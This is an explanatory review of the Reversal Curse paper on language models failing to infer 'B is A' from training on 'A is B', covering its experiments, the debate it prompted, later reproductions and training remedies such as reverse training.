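# The Reversal Curse paper: how it was received, reproduced and followed up

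## September 2023: what the paper tested and found

The Reversal Curse is a failure of generalization in large language models. A model trained only on sentences of the form "A is B" does not become more likely to produce A when given B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. In their example, a model trained on text containing the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" may correctly answer who Olaf Scholz was but fail to answer who the ninth Chancellor was.

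The paper tested autoregressive models, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. These included OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-1. During training, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the token that really came next a higher probability. Most of this happens in pretraining, on an enormous body of text. Finetuning continues the process on a smaller set of texts, which lets researchers add new facts to a model with relatively little computation. A question is in the forward direction if it follows the order of the training sentence and in the reverse direction if it follows the opposite order.

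The Reversal Curse concerns one of the simplest cases of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts it learned in training rather than from facts in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" at once, with no written steps, has presumably combined two stored facts internally. If it first writes out that Swift was born in 1989, the reasoning is in context.

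### An offshoot of an earlier project

The effect turned up during work on *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023), in which much the same team tested whether a model could act on a description it had seen only in training. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, such as one named Pangolin that answers in German, then asked for Pangolin's reply to an ordinary question without mentioning German in the prompt. When each description appeared in a single wording, repeated 300 times, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6% across seven such tasks, compared with 2% without finetuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise. With 300 different paraphrases of each description, the score rose to 17%. Paraphrasing, a form of data augmentation, became the team's standard way to help models generalize.

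The limitations listed near the end of that paper include one problem it did not fix. After finetuning on a sentence naming Johann Xavier Smith as the mayor of Icardsville in 2014, the model did not predict Smith's name when prompted for the mayor. The team called this the "Curse of Reversal" and suggested augmentation that shuffles the order of the items.

The follow-up paper came out later the same month. According to its contribution statement, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the effect, and Lukas Berglund designed and implemented Experiments 1 and 2. Meg Tong implemented an unpublished ablation of Experiment 2 (a rerun with part of the set-up changed or removed) and gave extensive feedback on the paper. Tong had a much larger part in the earlier project, where she designed the chatbot test suite and implemented its first experiments.

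Berglund, Tong and colleagues posted the paper's introduction on the forum LessWrong, where Owain Evans, who managed both projects, explained the motive in the comments. He said the chatbot results had shown models making out-of-context inferences that looked non-trivial, so it was useful to learn which inferences they could not make. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic independently reached related findings, as did Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li.

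### Experiment 1: a director nobody has heard of

Testing the effect properly requires facts that cannot already be in the model's training data, in either order, so the team used GPT-4 to make them up. In one example, Daphne Barrington is the director of a virtual reality masterpiece named "A Journey Through Time".

The invented facts fell into three subsets of 30. In the first, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of...". In the second, the description came first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The team used this third subset only in training, to show the model that such facts tend to occur in both orders. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 training documents, each a short statement about one person.

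After finetuning, the team tried each fact from the first two subsets with ten prompts that the model had not seen in training. For Barrington, a forward prompt supplied her name and left the model to produce the film. A reverse prompt supplied the film and left the model to produce her name. GPT-3-175B, the largest model, gave exactly the right words this often:

| Order in training | Forward direction | Reverse direction |
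|---|---|---|
| Name first, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% means little, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The paper's main finding is in the right-hand column. Guessing among the 30 names in the description-first subset would do no worse than the model did.

A model that gives the wrong name may still have partly learned the reverse fact. Finetuning could have made "Daphne Barrington" much more probable after a mention of the film, even if another name was still more probable. To check, the team compared the log-probability of the correct name (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it) with that of a randomly chosen wrong name from the finetuning set. They did this for each of the 30 name-first facts, averaging over the ten reverse prompts. In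 its exact form, the Reversal Curse is the claim that P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*n*ᵣ | *d*), where *d* is the description, *n* is the correct name and *n*ᵣ is the random one.

The results supported the claim. The team compared the correct and random names on four sizes of GPT-3, with three finetuning runs each, and applied two statistical tests to every run: a paired t-test for a difference in the averages, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any difference in the distributions. Neither showed a significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In one run of the largest model, the correct names averaged −10.47 and the random names −10.28, where a number closer to zero means a more likely name. With only thirty facts, the tests could have missed a slight advantage for the correct names. But in eleven of the twelve runs, the correct names were slightly less likely than the random ones,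 the opposite of such an advantage.

This is much stronger evidence than wrong answers alone, because it rules out the possibility that the model has partly learned the reversed fact and would produce it with a better prompt.

### What did not help

Proving a negative is hard, as the authors acknowledged, because some other training set-up might always succeed. They tried a fair number:

- They varied the learning rate and batch size, which control how large each training update is and how many examples go into it, on the smallest GPT-3 model and on Llama-1 with 7 billion parameters.
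- They moved up through the GPT-3 family from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Reverse accuracy stayed flat.
- They included the third subset, with its facts in both orders.
- They included the paraphrases, which had made the difference in the chatbot project.
- They replaced names and descriptions with questions and answers, and trained for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data). This became Experiment 3.
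- They tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and instead learns a short string of artificial tokens to place before the input. Over ten runs, the model did no better when the reverse prompt held the right description than when it held one from a different example.

The team wrote that "nothing helps". One of the authors explained on LessWrong that they were looking for counterexamples, meaning set-ups in which a model infers "B is A" without ever seeing a document where B comes before A, not for practical fixes. The same author expected that training on reversed text would probably work. The paper is therefore not evidence that the effect can't be fixed.

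Another doubt was about how the model was finetuned. OpenAI's service accepted each example as a prompt and a completion, and a researcher could choose to train the model only to produce the completion. If the name was in the prompt, this would not train the model to produce the name. The author replied that the team had trained on both parts.

### Experiment 2: celebrities and their parents

Experiment 1 shows the effect under artificial conditions. The evidence that it matters for a deployed model and real facts is weaker.

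The team took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 to name their parents. GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 child-parent pairs. The team then gave GPT-4 the parent from each pair and asked it to name a child, and it succeeded 33% of the time. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-4 names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but cannot name her son.

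GPT-4's scores of 79% and 33%, which people often quote side by side, cover different sets of questions. The 79% covers all the questions about parents, while the 33% covers only the 1,573 pairs whose parent GPT-4 had already named. Its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, so the paper's graph of this experiment leaves GPT-4 out. The reverse questions were also scored leniently. GPT-4 got ten tries at each, and one correct answer counted as a success, because the prompt asked for any child of the parent and a sibling of the celebrity would be a valid reply. The paper also reports a lower figure for GPT-4, 28%, which is probably the average over single tries.

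Both points suggest that the real gap is wider than 79% against 33%. But the way the team selected pairs tends to inflate the measured gap. Had they started from a list of parents and kept only those whose child GPT-4 could name, the parent-to-child direction would have scored 100% by construction. The results support a narrower claim, that of the pairs GPT-4 could complete from child to parent, it could not complete about two thirds from parent to child, even with ten attempts.

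All the Llama-1 models did much better at naming the parent than at naming the child. This is a useful check because those models were not used to compile the list. They also had no finetuning to avoid revealing information about private individuals. OpenAI may have finetuned GPT-4 in this way, which could make it decline to discuss a celebrity's mother.

The authors noted in their LessWrong post that GPT-4 could sometimes answer the Cruise example correctly with a different prompt, and one of them later conceded that they should have highlighted another case. They expected models to fail more reliably on less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht.

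### Experiment 3: reversing instructions

The third experiment returned to finetuning, using instructions instead of biographical facts. Half the design used instructions that gave the question before the answer, and the other half used instructions that gave the answer first, in the form of answer with X when you see question Y. The test in both cases was to ask the model the question and check whether it answered correctly.

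Each dataset held 1,100 instructions. For 1,000 of them, the team also included the matching question and answer as a demonstration, and they tested the model on the remaining 100. In the answer-first dataset, the model saw 1,000 instructions paired with demonstrations in the opposite order, so it could in principle have learned the general rule.

When the instructions put the question before the answer, Llama-1 models scored above 80% on the held-out instructions, and 88% at best. When the answer came first, they scored below 7%. Their best answer-first score in the main set of runs was 5%, about what a model would get by returning plausible answers at random. Longer training did not help, and accuracy fluctuated between 0% and 7% over 20 epochs.

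### Limits, and a sketch of a cause

The authors were fairly open about the limits of their experiments. Experiments 1 and 3 used finetuning on small synthetic datasets, because pretraining a model from scratch would have cost too much. Evans said on LessWrong that he would expect similar results if the same facts were included in pretraining, but the team did not test this. Experiment 2 used GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in its training data. The authors supposed that the data mentions the celebrity before the parent far more often than the reverse, which would explain the gap. They could not check this, and they called their conclusions from the experiment tentative. They also expected the curse to be partly hidden in practice, because large training sets often contain useful facts in both orders.

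The failure also disappears when the fact is in the prompt. If GPT-4 is given the sentence "A is B", it can infer "B is A". So the models do have the concept of a symmetric relation, and the failure comes from how training on a sentence changes the weights. The original abstract nonetheless used the phrase "a basic failure of logical deduction", which does not appear in the abstract of the conference version (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024). The body of the paper was already more careful in 2023. It noted that a language model learns to predict what people write, so a model that had deduced the reversed fact might still not produce it. The paper therefore put more weight on a statistical point. In ordinary text, "B is A" is more likely to occur if "A is B" does, so a model that had learned this pattern should raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B".

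Berglund, Tong and colleagues only briefly sketched why models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A", and left the explanation mostly to future work. They suggested that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" may slightly change the model's internal representation of Barrington so that it carries information about the film. It would make sense for the same update to add information about Barrington to the representation of the film. But the update is "myopic", as they put it, because it depends on how well the model predicts the film given the name, not on whether the model might later have to predict the name given the film. They added that this does not rule out a model learning, from wide experience of text, to store such facts symmetrically, though their own models had not.

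## Autumn 2023: the argument over what the failure means

One of the paper's authors wrote on LessWrong that the result had surprised many of the AI researchers the team talked to before publishing. Other readers thought it obvious. Hardly anyone disputed that the models had failed in the experiments, but people disagreed about whether the failure exposed a deep flaw in neural networks or only a quirk in how language models look up facts.

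### Gary Marcus's case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of neural networks, took the first view in an essay that autumn. He traced the failure back to 1988, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique of neural networks in the journal *Cognition*. Much of it concerned the systematicity of thought, meaning that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts combine the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that nothing about a neural network guarantees this. Marcus added that we expect even creatures without language to understand a relation in both orders.

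Marcus's own book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) gave a reason to expect such failures. A rule such as "if x is y's parent, then y is x's child" holds for any x and y, so a system with explicit variables can store the rule once and apply it to new people. A network without variables has to rely on its training examples. In many real problems, those examples can't cover every case, and Marcus argued that the network fails on cases beyond them.

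He had reported a related failure in 1998, which he described in an interview with Leah Hoffmann, *Not on the Best Path* (2025). He trained small networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some new even numbers but systematically failed on odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never been trained to produce a final 1.

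Marcus saw the Reversal Curse as the same problem in a much larger network. He compared it to a counterexample in mathematics, such as 9, which disproves the claim that all odd numbers are prime even though 3, 5 and 7 fit it. He wrote that the field needed "genuinely new ideas", either new mechanisms or different approaches altogether. He suggested that the mechanisms might be neurosymbolic, combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, also titled *The Reversal Curse*, called the result one of the clearest recent arguments for this kind of AI.

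The reversal curse is less closely connected to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument than Marcus suggested. Systematicity concerns what a thinker can represent, and language models can handle both orders of a relation when the fact is in the prompt. In an appendix to *The Reversal Curse*, the team gave four sizes of GPT-3 the invented facts from Experiment 1 in the prompt, along with three worked examples. The models reversed between 97% and 100% of the facts. Since the people were fictitious, the models were reversing facts absent from their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a network without explicit variables cannot extrapolate.

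Marcus knew that models could reverse a fact when it was given in the prompt, because Evans had sent him a comparison. He attributed this to template matching and said that models have "pointillistic" knowledge, meaning that their answers depend on the precise question and on what happened to be in the training set. This part of his argument holds up better, and Experiment 1 supports it.

His closing example reverses the direction of the failure, though this doesn't affect his argument. He imagined a system that knows Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son but cannot work out that she is his mother. GPT-4 could name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son, as Evans's summary in the same essay states.

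### Running the world's software

Marcus wrote that a system with this flaw has "no business running all the world's software". Language models have since become very good at writing software. In June 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", in a post that Willison (2026) collected on his weblog. Karpathy's examples ranged from dashboards and single-use apps to giant research projects.

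Marcus would probably reply with an argument he has made about coding agents in general, not about the Reversal Curse. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he used that phrase for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and argued that it succeeds because it is not a pure language model. He pointed to leaked source code with a 3,167-line kernel at its center, much of it one large IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points. He also counts running code as symbolic AI. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Belle and Marcus also argue against the view that "scaling is all you need".

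This is a reasonable point about the product, but it only partly justifies the 2023 remark, since a language model still writes the code. It also omits a simpler explanation, which is that a coding agent reads the relevant files into its prompt, and models could already reverse facts in the prompt in 2023. The Reversal Curse may therefore matter little for this kind of work, whether or not anyone has fixed it.

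### Recall or reasoning

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks, told Berglund, Tong and colleagues on LessWrong that he found the result unsurprising. In his account, a model stores a fact as a look-up table entry that amounts to "when you see A, output B". Going from B to A would require a separate entry, which training on "A is B" does not create.

Nanda sketched how a model might recall the name of Tom Cruise's mother. Early in the network, the model copies information about the previous token onto the token "Cruise". A neuron then activates only if the current token is "Cruise" and the previous one is "Tom", and it makes the model output "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" in turn. Nothing in this mechanism responds to "Pfeiffer" as an input. Nanda could not see a reasonable way for a model to implement the symmetry.

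This account of the mechanism was based on intuition, not measurement. It fits earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, cited in *The Reversal Curse*, in which editing a fact inside a model changed it in one direction only. But the look-up cannot depend on exact wording, although one LessWrong commenter suspected it might, because the models in Experiment 1 often answered forward prompts whose wording they had never seen. They had learned something more general than a sentence, though it still worked in only one direction.

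In *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, a post on his machine learning blog, James Betker (2023) gave a similar account, with more emphasis on what the model has room to store. As a model reads a prompt, it loads relevant facts into a limited working space, which he compared to the registers of a computer processor. It loads many facts for "Tom Cruise" because they helped it predict its training text. "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" appears so rarely that using capacity to store facts about her would do little to improve the model's predictions. Betker thought that this loading step involves no logic and that all of a model's reasoning happens in context. On this view, the Reversal Curse is a failure of recall and is not evidence about the model's ability to reason.

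One commenter's trick with GPT-4 supports him. The commenter asked for Pfeiffer's son and told GPT-4 to list celebrities and their mothers if it did not know, and it usually found the answer. GPT-4 could recall the fact in the forward direction, then reverse it once it was in context.

However, the rarity of a name cannot be the whole explanation. In Experiment 1, each document contained both the name and the description, so neither was rarer than the other in the finetuning data, and the models still failed in reverse. Betker's claim that all reasoning happens in context is also hard to reconcile with the team's earlier chatbot experiments, in which finetuned models sometimes acted on descriptions that were not in the prompt. If training can sometimes support such inferences, it is fair to ask why it does not support the much simpler reversal.

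Karpathy thought the Reversal Curse was a special case of a "weird partial generalization" and spoke of "patchy LLM knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son* (2023). The newsletter Ben's Bites reported him as saying that models learn a fact in the "direction" of the context in which it occurred and may not generalize to other directions. He added that he still lacked a good intuition for it.

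### What "is" means

Several readers objected that "A is B" often does not imply "B is A". One LessWrong commenter pointed out that "The apple is red" does not mean that red is the apple, and asked how the result could be "a basic failure of logical deduction". On Language Log, a reader who signed as John from Cincinnati defended the models' behavior as "proper caution", since we do not conclude from "Socrates is a man" that "man" means the same as "Socrates".

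Other readers there answered that the test sentences were not like this. Dennis Paul Himes noted that the definite article is a major clue, because "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" implies identity, while "a man" implies membership of a group. Thomas Shaw agreed that "is" is not always symmetrical, but said that a system that reasons should be able to tell the difference, and that always assuming the reverse would be as bad as never assuming it.

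The paper's opening example, Olaf Scholz as the ninth Chancellor of Germany, was more ambiguous than its invented ones. J.W. Brewer, another Language Log reader, pointed out that Scholz is the ninth only if the count starts with the Federal Republic in 1949. If it starts in 1871, the ninth is Friedrich Ebert. The published abstract uses the cosmonaut Valentina Tereshkova instead.

After reading the design of Experiment 1, the LessWrong commenter narrowed the objection but did not drop it. The commenter agreed that people would accept the reversed sentences, but argued that they do so because they know what a composer or a chancellor is. By this argument, a model that failed would lack knowledge about such roles, not basic logic.

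The authors had a better answer to the general worry about "is" than an argument about grammar. A model that was unsure whether a sentence could be reversed should still raise the probability of the reversed version somewhat, and theirs did not raise it at all. *The Reversal Curse* puts the expectation formally in a footnote. If "*n* is *d*" occurs in the training data, then

P(*d* is *n*) > P(*d*′ is *n*′),

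where *n* is a name, *d* is its description, and *n*′ and *d*′ are a name and a description that each occur in the data but have been paired at random. This requires only that reversed sentences be more common than chance, which is true even if many uses of "is" cannot be reversed. One of the authors made a similar point about relations that plainly have a direction. "A mothered B" does not imply "B mothered A", but it does make it likelier that B knows A, so an association from B back to A would still be useful.

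A subtler objection is that if thousands of people say "A is B" and nobody ever says "B is A", a reader might infer that there is some reason not to say it. The thread never really settled this. The experiment partly addresses the objection, because the finetuning data included other facts in both orders, and the test prompts included plain questions, which call for the name whether or not people usually put the description first.

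The authors kept the phrase about logical deduction in the abstract for a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, but dropped it from the abstract published in 2024. The later abstract says only that models "do not generalize a prevalent pattern in their training set", and adds that they can deduce the reverse when "A is B" appears in context. The introduction still presents the logical reading as one perspective on why the result matters. The change made the abstract match what the experiments had measured, without altering the finding.

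### Does it matter in practice?

One LessWrong commenter objected more broadly to results of this kind, arguing that if a model falls short of some ideal standard but does no worse on real tasks, perhaps the standard should be dropped. Few people ask who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. If many did, the answer would appear in the training data in that order and the model could memorize it. Storing every fact in both directions might also take up capacity that the network could put to better use.

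Berglund and colleagues accepted much of this. One of them wrote that the effect did not seem to impede performance much, given that people had not noticed it earlier. But popular facts are the easier case because they tend to appear in both orders. Someone using a model for new scientific research may need facts that are recent, underrated or widely misunderstood, and these could be important without being well represented in the training data. This problem was plausible, but nobody in the thread measured how often it occurs.

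The authors were mainly interested in out-of-context reasoning in general. Their earlier paper had treated this ability as relevant to whether models might become aware of their own situation without anyone intending it. One author was also interested in how it might affect whether models could develop goals of their own or deceive people.

The result also bears on world models, the internal representations that a language model may have of people, things and their relations. One reader had expected a large model to store an abstract link between Cruise and his mother, which it could express in many ways. Another commenter suggested that a model might instead store what looks like a single fact several times, for different contexts, much as a "denormalized" database keeps copies of the same information in different places. The commenter warned that a safety technique that works only because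 today's models store facts separately could stop working on later models with more unified representations.

The authors agreed that people should not assume a model represents the world as humans do just because it gives humanlike answers to many prompts. The evidence supports this modest conclusion. The experiments count against one natural idea of a world model, where a single link between two things can be followed from either end, but they do not show that language models have no world model.

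### Do people do the same?

The paper's introduction says that a person who learns that Scholz was the ninth Chancellor can also say who the ninth Chancellor was. Many readers were less sure that people can reverse what they learn so easily. Reciting the alphabet backwards is hard, for example, and Betker noted that he can often picture a face when he hears a name but struggles to recall the name when he sees a face.

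Evans made the same comparison in remarks quoted by The Decoder, saying that it seems harder to retrieve information in reverse order. The published paper cites psychological research in which people found backward recall harder than forward recall. It also cites a study in which primates often failed to apply what they had learned in one temporal order to the reverse order. But the authors knew of no human effect as stark as the Reversal Curse. Much of the human research also concerns memorized sequences, and recalling those is a poor match for recalling a fact about two things.

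Readers proposed a closer test, which would ask one group of people to name a celebrity's mother and another group to name the mother's child. One commenter expected people to fail in the same direction as GPT-4. Another expected the opposite, because many people who could never come up with the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer might still recognize it. An author offered to include any results in a later version of the paper.

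Marcus thought the comparison with people was irrelevant. He wrote that nobody would accept a calculator that was slower and less accurate on awkward numbers just because people are, and that computers should make the best use of the information they have. That is a fair standard for a product, but it does not help to decide whether the models learn differently from people.

### Andrew Mayne's test

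In November 2023 Andrew Mayne, in *Is the Reversal Curse Real?*, challenged the finding with his own finetuning test. He trained GPT-3.5 on invented facts about a made-up book by Tom Cruise, leaving the prompt empty and putting each whole training text in the completion. The model could then sometimes name Cruise when asked about the book.

This changed less than it seemed to, since the team had already trained on both prompt and completion. They also thought Mayne's test was flawed because it used only one name, so the training might have made the model more likely to say "Tom Cruise" whatever the question, without linking him to the book. Asking the finetuned model about other invented books would have helped to separate the two explanations. A commenter on LessWrong understood from the post that the method had worked for Cruise but not for an invented name, Uriah Hawthorne, which also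 suggests that Cruise's fame was responsible.

Mayne's test is therefore weak evidence against the Reversal Curse. In the same exchange, one commenter worried that an unannounced change to OpenAI's finetuning service could undermine experiments like these, since OpenAI did not guarantee that the service would stay the same.

A commenter also pointed out a problem with the paper's best-known example, which the authors came to regret using. Sources refer to Cruise's mother by different names, which gives GPT-4 another reason to fail when asked about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The authors had not known about this when they published. The commenter thought most of the other celebrity examples still worked, and the experiments on invented people did not depend on Cruise.

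### Solving the problem or sidestepping it

Another commenter asked why the team had not tried the most obvious remedy, reversing some of the text during pretraining. An autoregressive model learns in one direction only because its developers train it to predict the next token. They could just as well train it to predict earlier tokens from later ones.

Almost everyone in the thread expected this to work, but they disagreed about what it would prove. One reader replied that it "isn't really 'solving' the thing people find interesting", because it amounts to adding "B is A" to the training data. The paper's definition of the Reversal Curse supports this view, since it concerns what a model can infer when "B is A" is not in the training data.

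The commenter who had proposed training on reversed text as a remedy disputed that this was a cheat. The commenter argued that nobody knows how the human brain learns, and that it might also practice predicting in both directions. If so, a model trained this way would be more like a brain, and the Reversal Curse would show only that one common training method is worse than another.

One author's guess about human memory gives this argument some support. The author suspected that people also learn in one direction, and learn facts both ways by repeating them in both orders, as a student of Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house". If so, people also depend on something like reversed training data, although they produce it themselves.

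The distinction matters a good deal for what we can conclude about generalization from the result, though it hardly matters to someone who just wants a model that answers questions in both directions. Researchers still draw it. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, present their model design as the first to break the Reversal Curse without "side-stepping" it through specialized data augmentation or by letting the model see later tokens.

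## 2023 to 2025: reproductions and training methods that remove the effect

The original experiments added new facts only by finetuning and could not check what GPT-4 had seen in pretraining. Two other studies from 2023 largely fill these gaps.

### Evidence from pretraining

Influence functions estimate how much a model's output would change if a given text were added to its training data. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used them in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which came out a month before the Reversal Curse paper. In one test, they looked for the training texts that made a model more likely to complete "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The most influential texts consistently had a phrase like "first President of the United States" before the name. For the larger models, these texts varied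 a good deal in wording but kept the same order.

The team also wrote artificial training texts and measured their influence. According to *The Reversal Curse*, texts in the matching order had far more influence than reversed ones, and the effect extended to translation. These results are evidence about pretraining, which the finetuning experiments could not provide. But influence functions rely on a series of approximations, and outsiders could not repeat the measurements because Anthropic's models were private.

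Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies they had generated for 100,000 fictional people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on a certain date in Princeton, then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

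The models Allen-Zhu and Li trained could almost never name a person from their attributes, even when the question gave all six and asked only for a first name. Writing five versions of each biography and shuffling the sentences did not help, and neither did using larger models or 50 times as many people. Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li moved the name after some of the attributes in the biographies.

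In some of the failed versions, every sentence began with the full name, so the name often followed an attribute. But the model had already seen the name in the first sentence and could presumably copy it instead of learning to work it out from the attributes.

Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly what data their models were trained on. They pointed out that a correct answer from a model trained on web text may mean only that the training data contained the same question in some form. They therefore treated their tests of GPT-4 as illustrations. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. Given a Bible verse, it could find the preceding one by recalling the given verse's number, subtracting one and looking up the result. This works because web pages print verse numbers both before and after the verses.

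### Retests on newer models

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, using the original invented celebrities. They gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, one of them correct. Before finetuning, it scored about as well as guessing, which suggests that its pretraining data did not include the published dataset.

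After finetuning on facts with the name first, the model scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Whatever description the question contained, the model always chose names it had learned to produce after a description. This reproduces the failure, but a bias that strong could hide a weak link to the correct name. The original comparison of log-probabilities is therefore better evidence that no such link exists. When the team put the whole dataset in the prompt instead, the model scored nearly perfectly.

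Lampinen and colleagues also found that finetuning did somewhat better on a dataset of 110 categories of animals and objects, linked by shared properties, with the real words replaced by nonsense. Models finetuned on it did better than chance on reversed facts. The team suggested that models can also infer the answer from related sentences. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings. Tests that use isolated facts about invented people may therefore make the Reversal Curse look more severe than it is for well-connected knowledge.

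The question about Tom Cruise's mother is no longer a useful test. *The Reversal Curse* itself gives "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" as an example of a wording that is probably rare in training data, and papers and news stories have since repeated the question and its answer. A model trained on recent web text has probably seen the fact in both orders, so it can answer correctly without reversing anything.

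### Why paraphrasing failed and reordering works

Within a few months of the original paper, other teams were using data augmentation to remove most of the Reversal Curse, although the paper's abstract says that it "is not alleviated by data augmentation". The results are compatible because the paraphrases in the original experiments kept each fact in the same order. For example, all thirty paraphrases of the statement that Daphne Barrington directed a film put her name first, so the model never had to predict her name from the film. The training data also included facts in both orders, but these were about other people.

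The methods that work train the model to predict the earlier item from the later one for the facts being tested. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this also holds for masked training. The claim about data augmentation in the Reversal Curse paper's abstract is therefore too broad, because the experiments showed only that augmentation fails if it preserves the order of the facts being tested. The dispute that began on LessWrong in 2023 is about whether changing the order solves the problem or sidesteps it.

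### Reversing the training text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, tried the remedy that many readers had expected to work. They trained models on each text twice, once as written and once reversed, using ordinary next-token prediction both times. In effect, the reversed text is a second language for the model to learn. One of their examples, with the date left out, looks like this:

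| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Reversed by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Reversed with names whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |

Both reversed versions train the model to predict "Cruise" after his mother's name. But people will ask about "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", not "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". A model trained on the word-by-word version also has to work out that these are the same name, and it struggles to do so as names get longer. The team showed this with pairs of artificial names made of code words. The training data gave every pair in the forward direction and half of the pairs in reverse, and the test covered the remaining reversals:

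| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Reversed with names whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Software that detects names can keep them whole. Cutting the text at random into short segments and reversing their order takes less computation. This method also scored 100% in the test above, provided that the segments could be at least as long as the names.

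The team then repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test. Given all six attributes, models trained on word-by-word reversals produced 99.3% of last names but no full names, since the last name comes first in reversed text. Models trained with names kept whole produced 99.0% of full names but only 0.3% of last names when asked for the last name alone, because they had to produce the first name before the last. No method worked when the question gave only a birth date. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the attributes, and the team thinks the model links it to them jointly rather than individually.

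Golovneva and colleagues also finetuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on invented celebrities, much as in Experiment 1. For facts with the name first, the model's accuracy at naming the person from the description rose from 0% to 89.7% with names kept whole, and to 99.0% with random segments. Its accuracy at producing a description from a name rose only from 4% to 6% with names kept whole, but reached 70% with random segments. The segments have to be long enough to hold what the model must produce, and a description is longer than a name.

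The gains in pretraining were much smaller. The team pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. With ten tries per question, reverse training raised the success rate from 3.9% to 10.4%. Low scores are not surprising because both models were small and had no finetuning, but reverse training was still far from removing the effect.

The main drawback of reverse training is that the model has to process every text twice. On nine ordinary benchmarks, the model trained with random segments averaged 48.8%. A model trained once on the same text averaged 47.5%, while one trained on twice as much text, using the same computing power as reverse training, averaged 49.4%. Reverse training therefore helps slightly when text is scarce but hurts slightly when computing power is limited. Detecting names was also slow, so the team kept them whole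 in only 5% of the reversed pretraining text.

*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to cut each sentence into meaningful phrases, then trained on the phrases in their original, reversed or shuffled order. This raised accuracy at naming the original paper's invented celebrities in the reverse direction from 0% to 100%, but the second model has to process every training sentence.

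### Having the model write out its own inferences

Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, and Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to improve the finetuning data. Before finetuning, they prompted a language model to draw conclusions from the training texts, then added those conclusions to the data.

They did this in two ways. In the first, they gave a model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and inferences. The prompt included worked examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the second, they put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked what followed from one document given the rest.

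On the original celebrity data, this method raised Gemini's reverse score from near zero to about the near-perfect level it reached with the dataset in the prompt. It has an advantage over reversing the words because the added sentences are normal English and the model can change "taller" to "shorter" where the meaning requires it. The method also helped with other inferences, such as concluding that all troff are yomp because all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. In many of the tests on linked categories, it did better than putting the data in the prompt.

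The method requires extra computing power before training begins. Putting a whole dataset in the prompt is practical for a few thousand short documents but seems infeasible for a pretraining corpus. The quality of the added data is also limited by the model's reasoning in context, which got much worse when the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. When the training data gave only one fact about a category, the method helped little with questions about what followed from that fact.

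These results come from two sizes of a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team thought the results would probably extend to other models, because earlier work had found both the Reversal Curse and the ability to reverse facts given in the context across several models.

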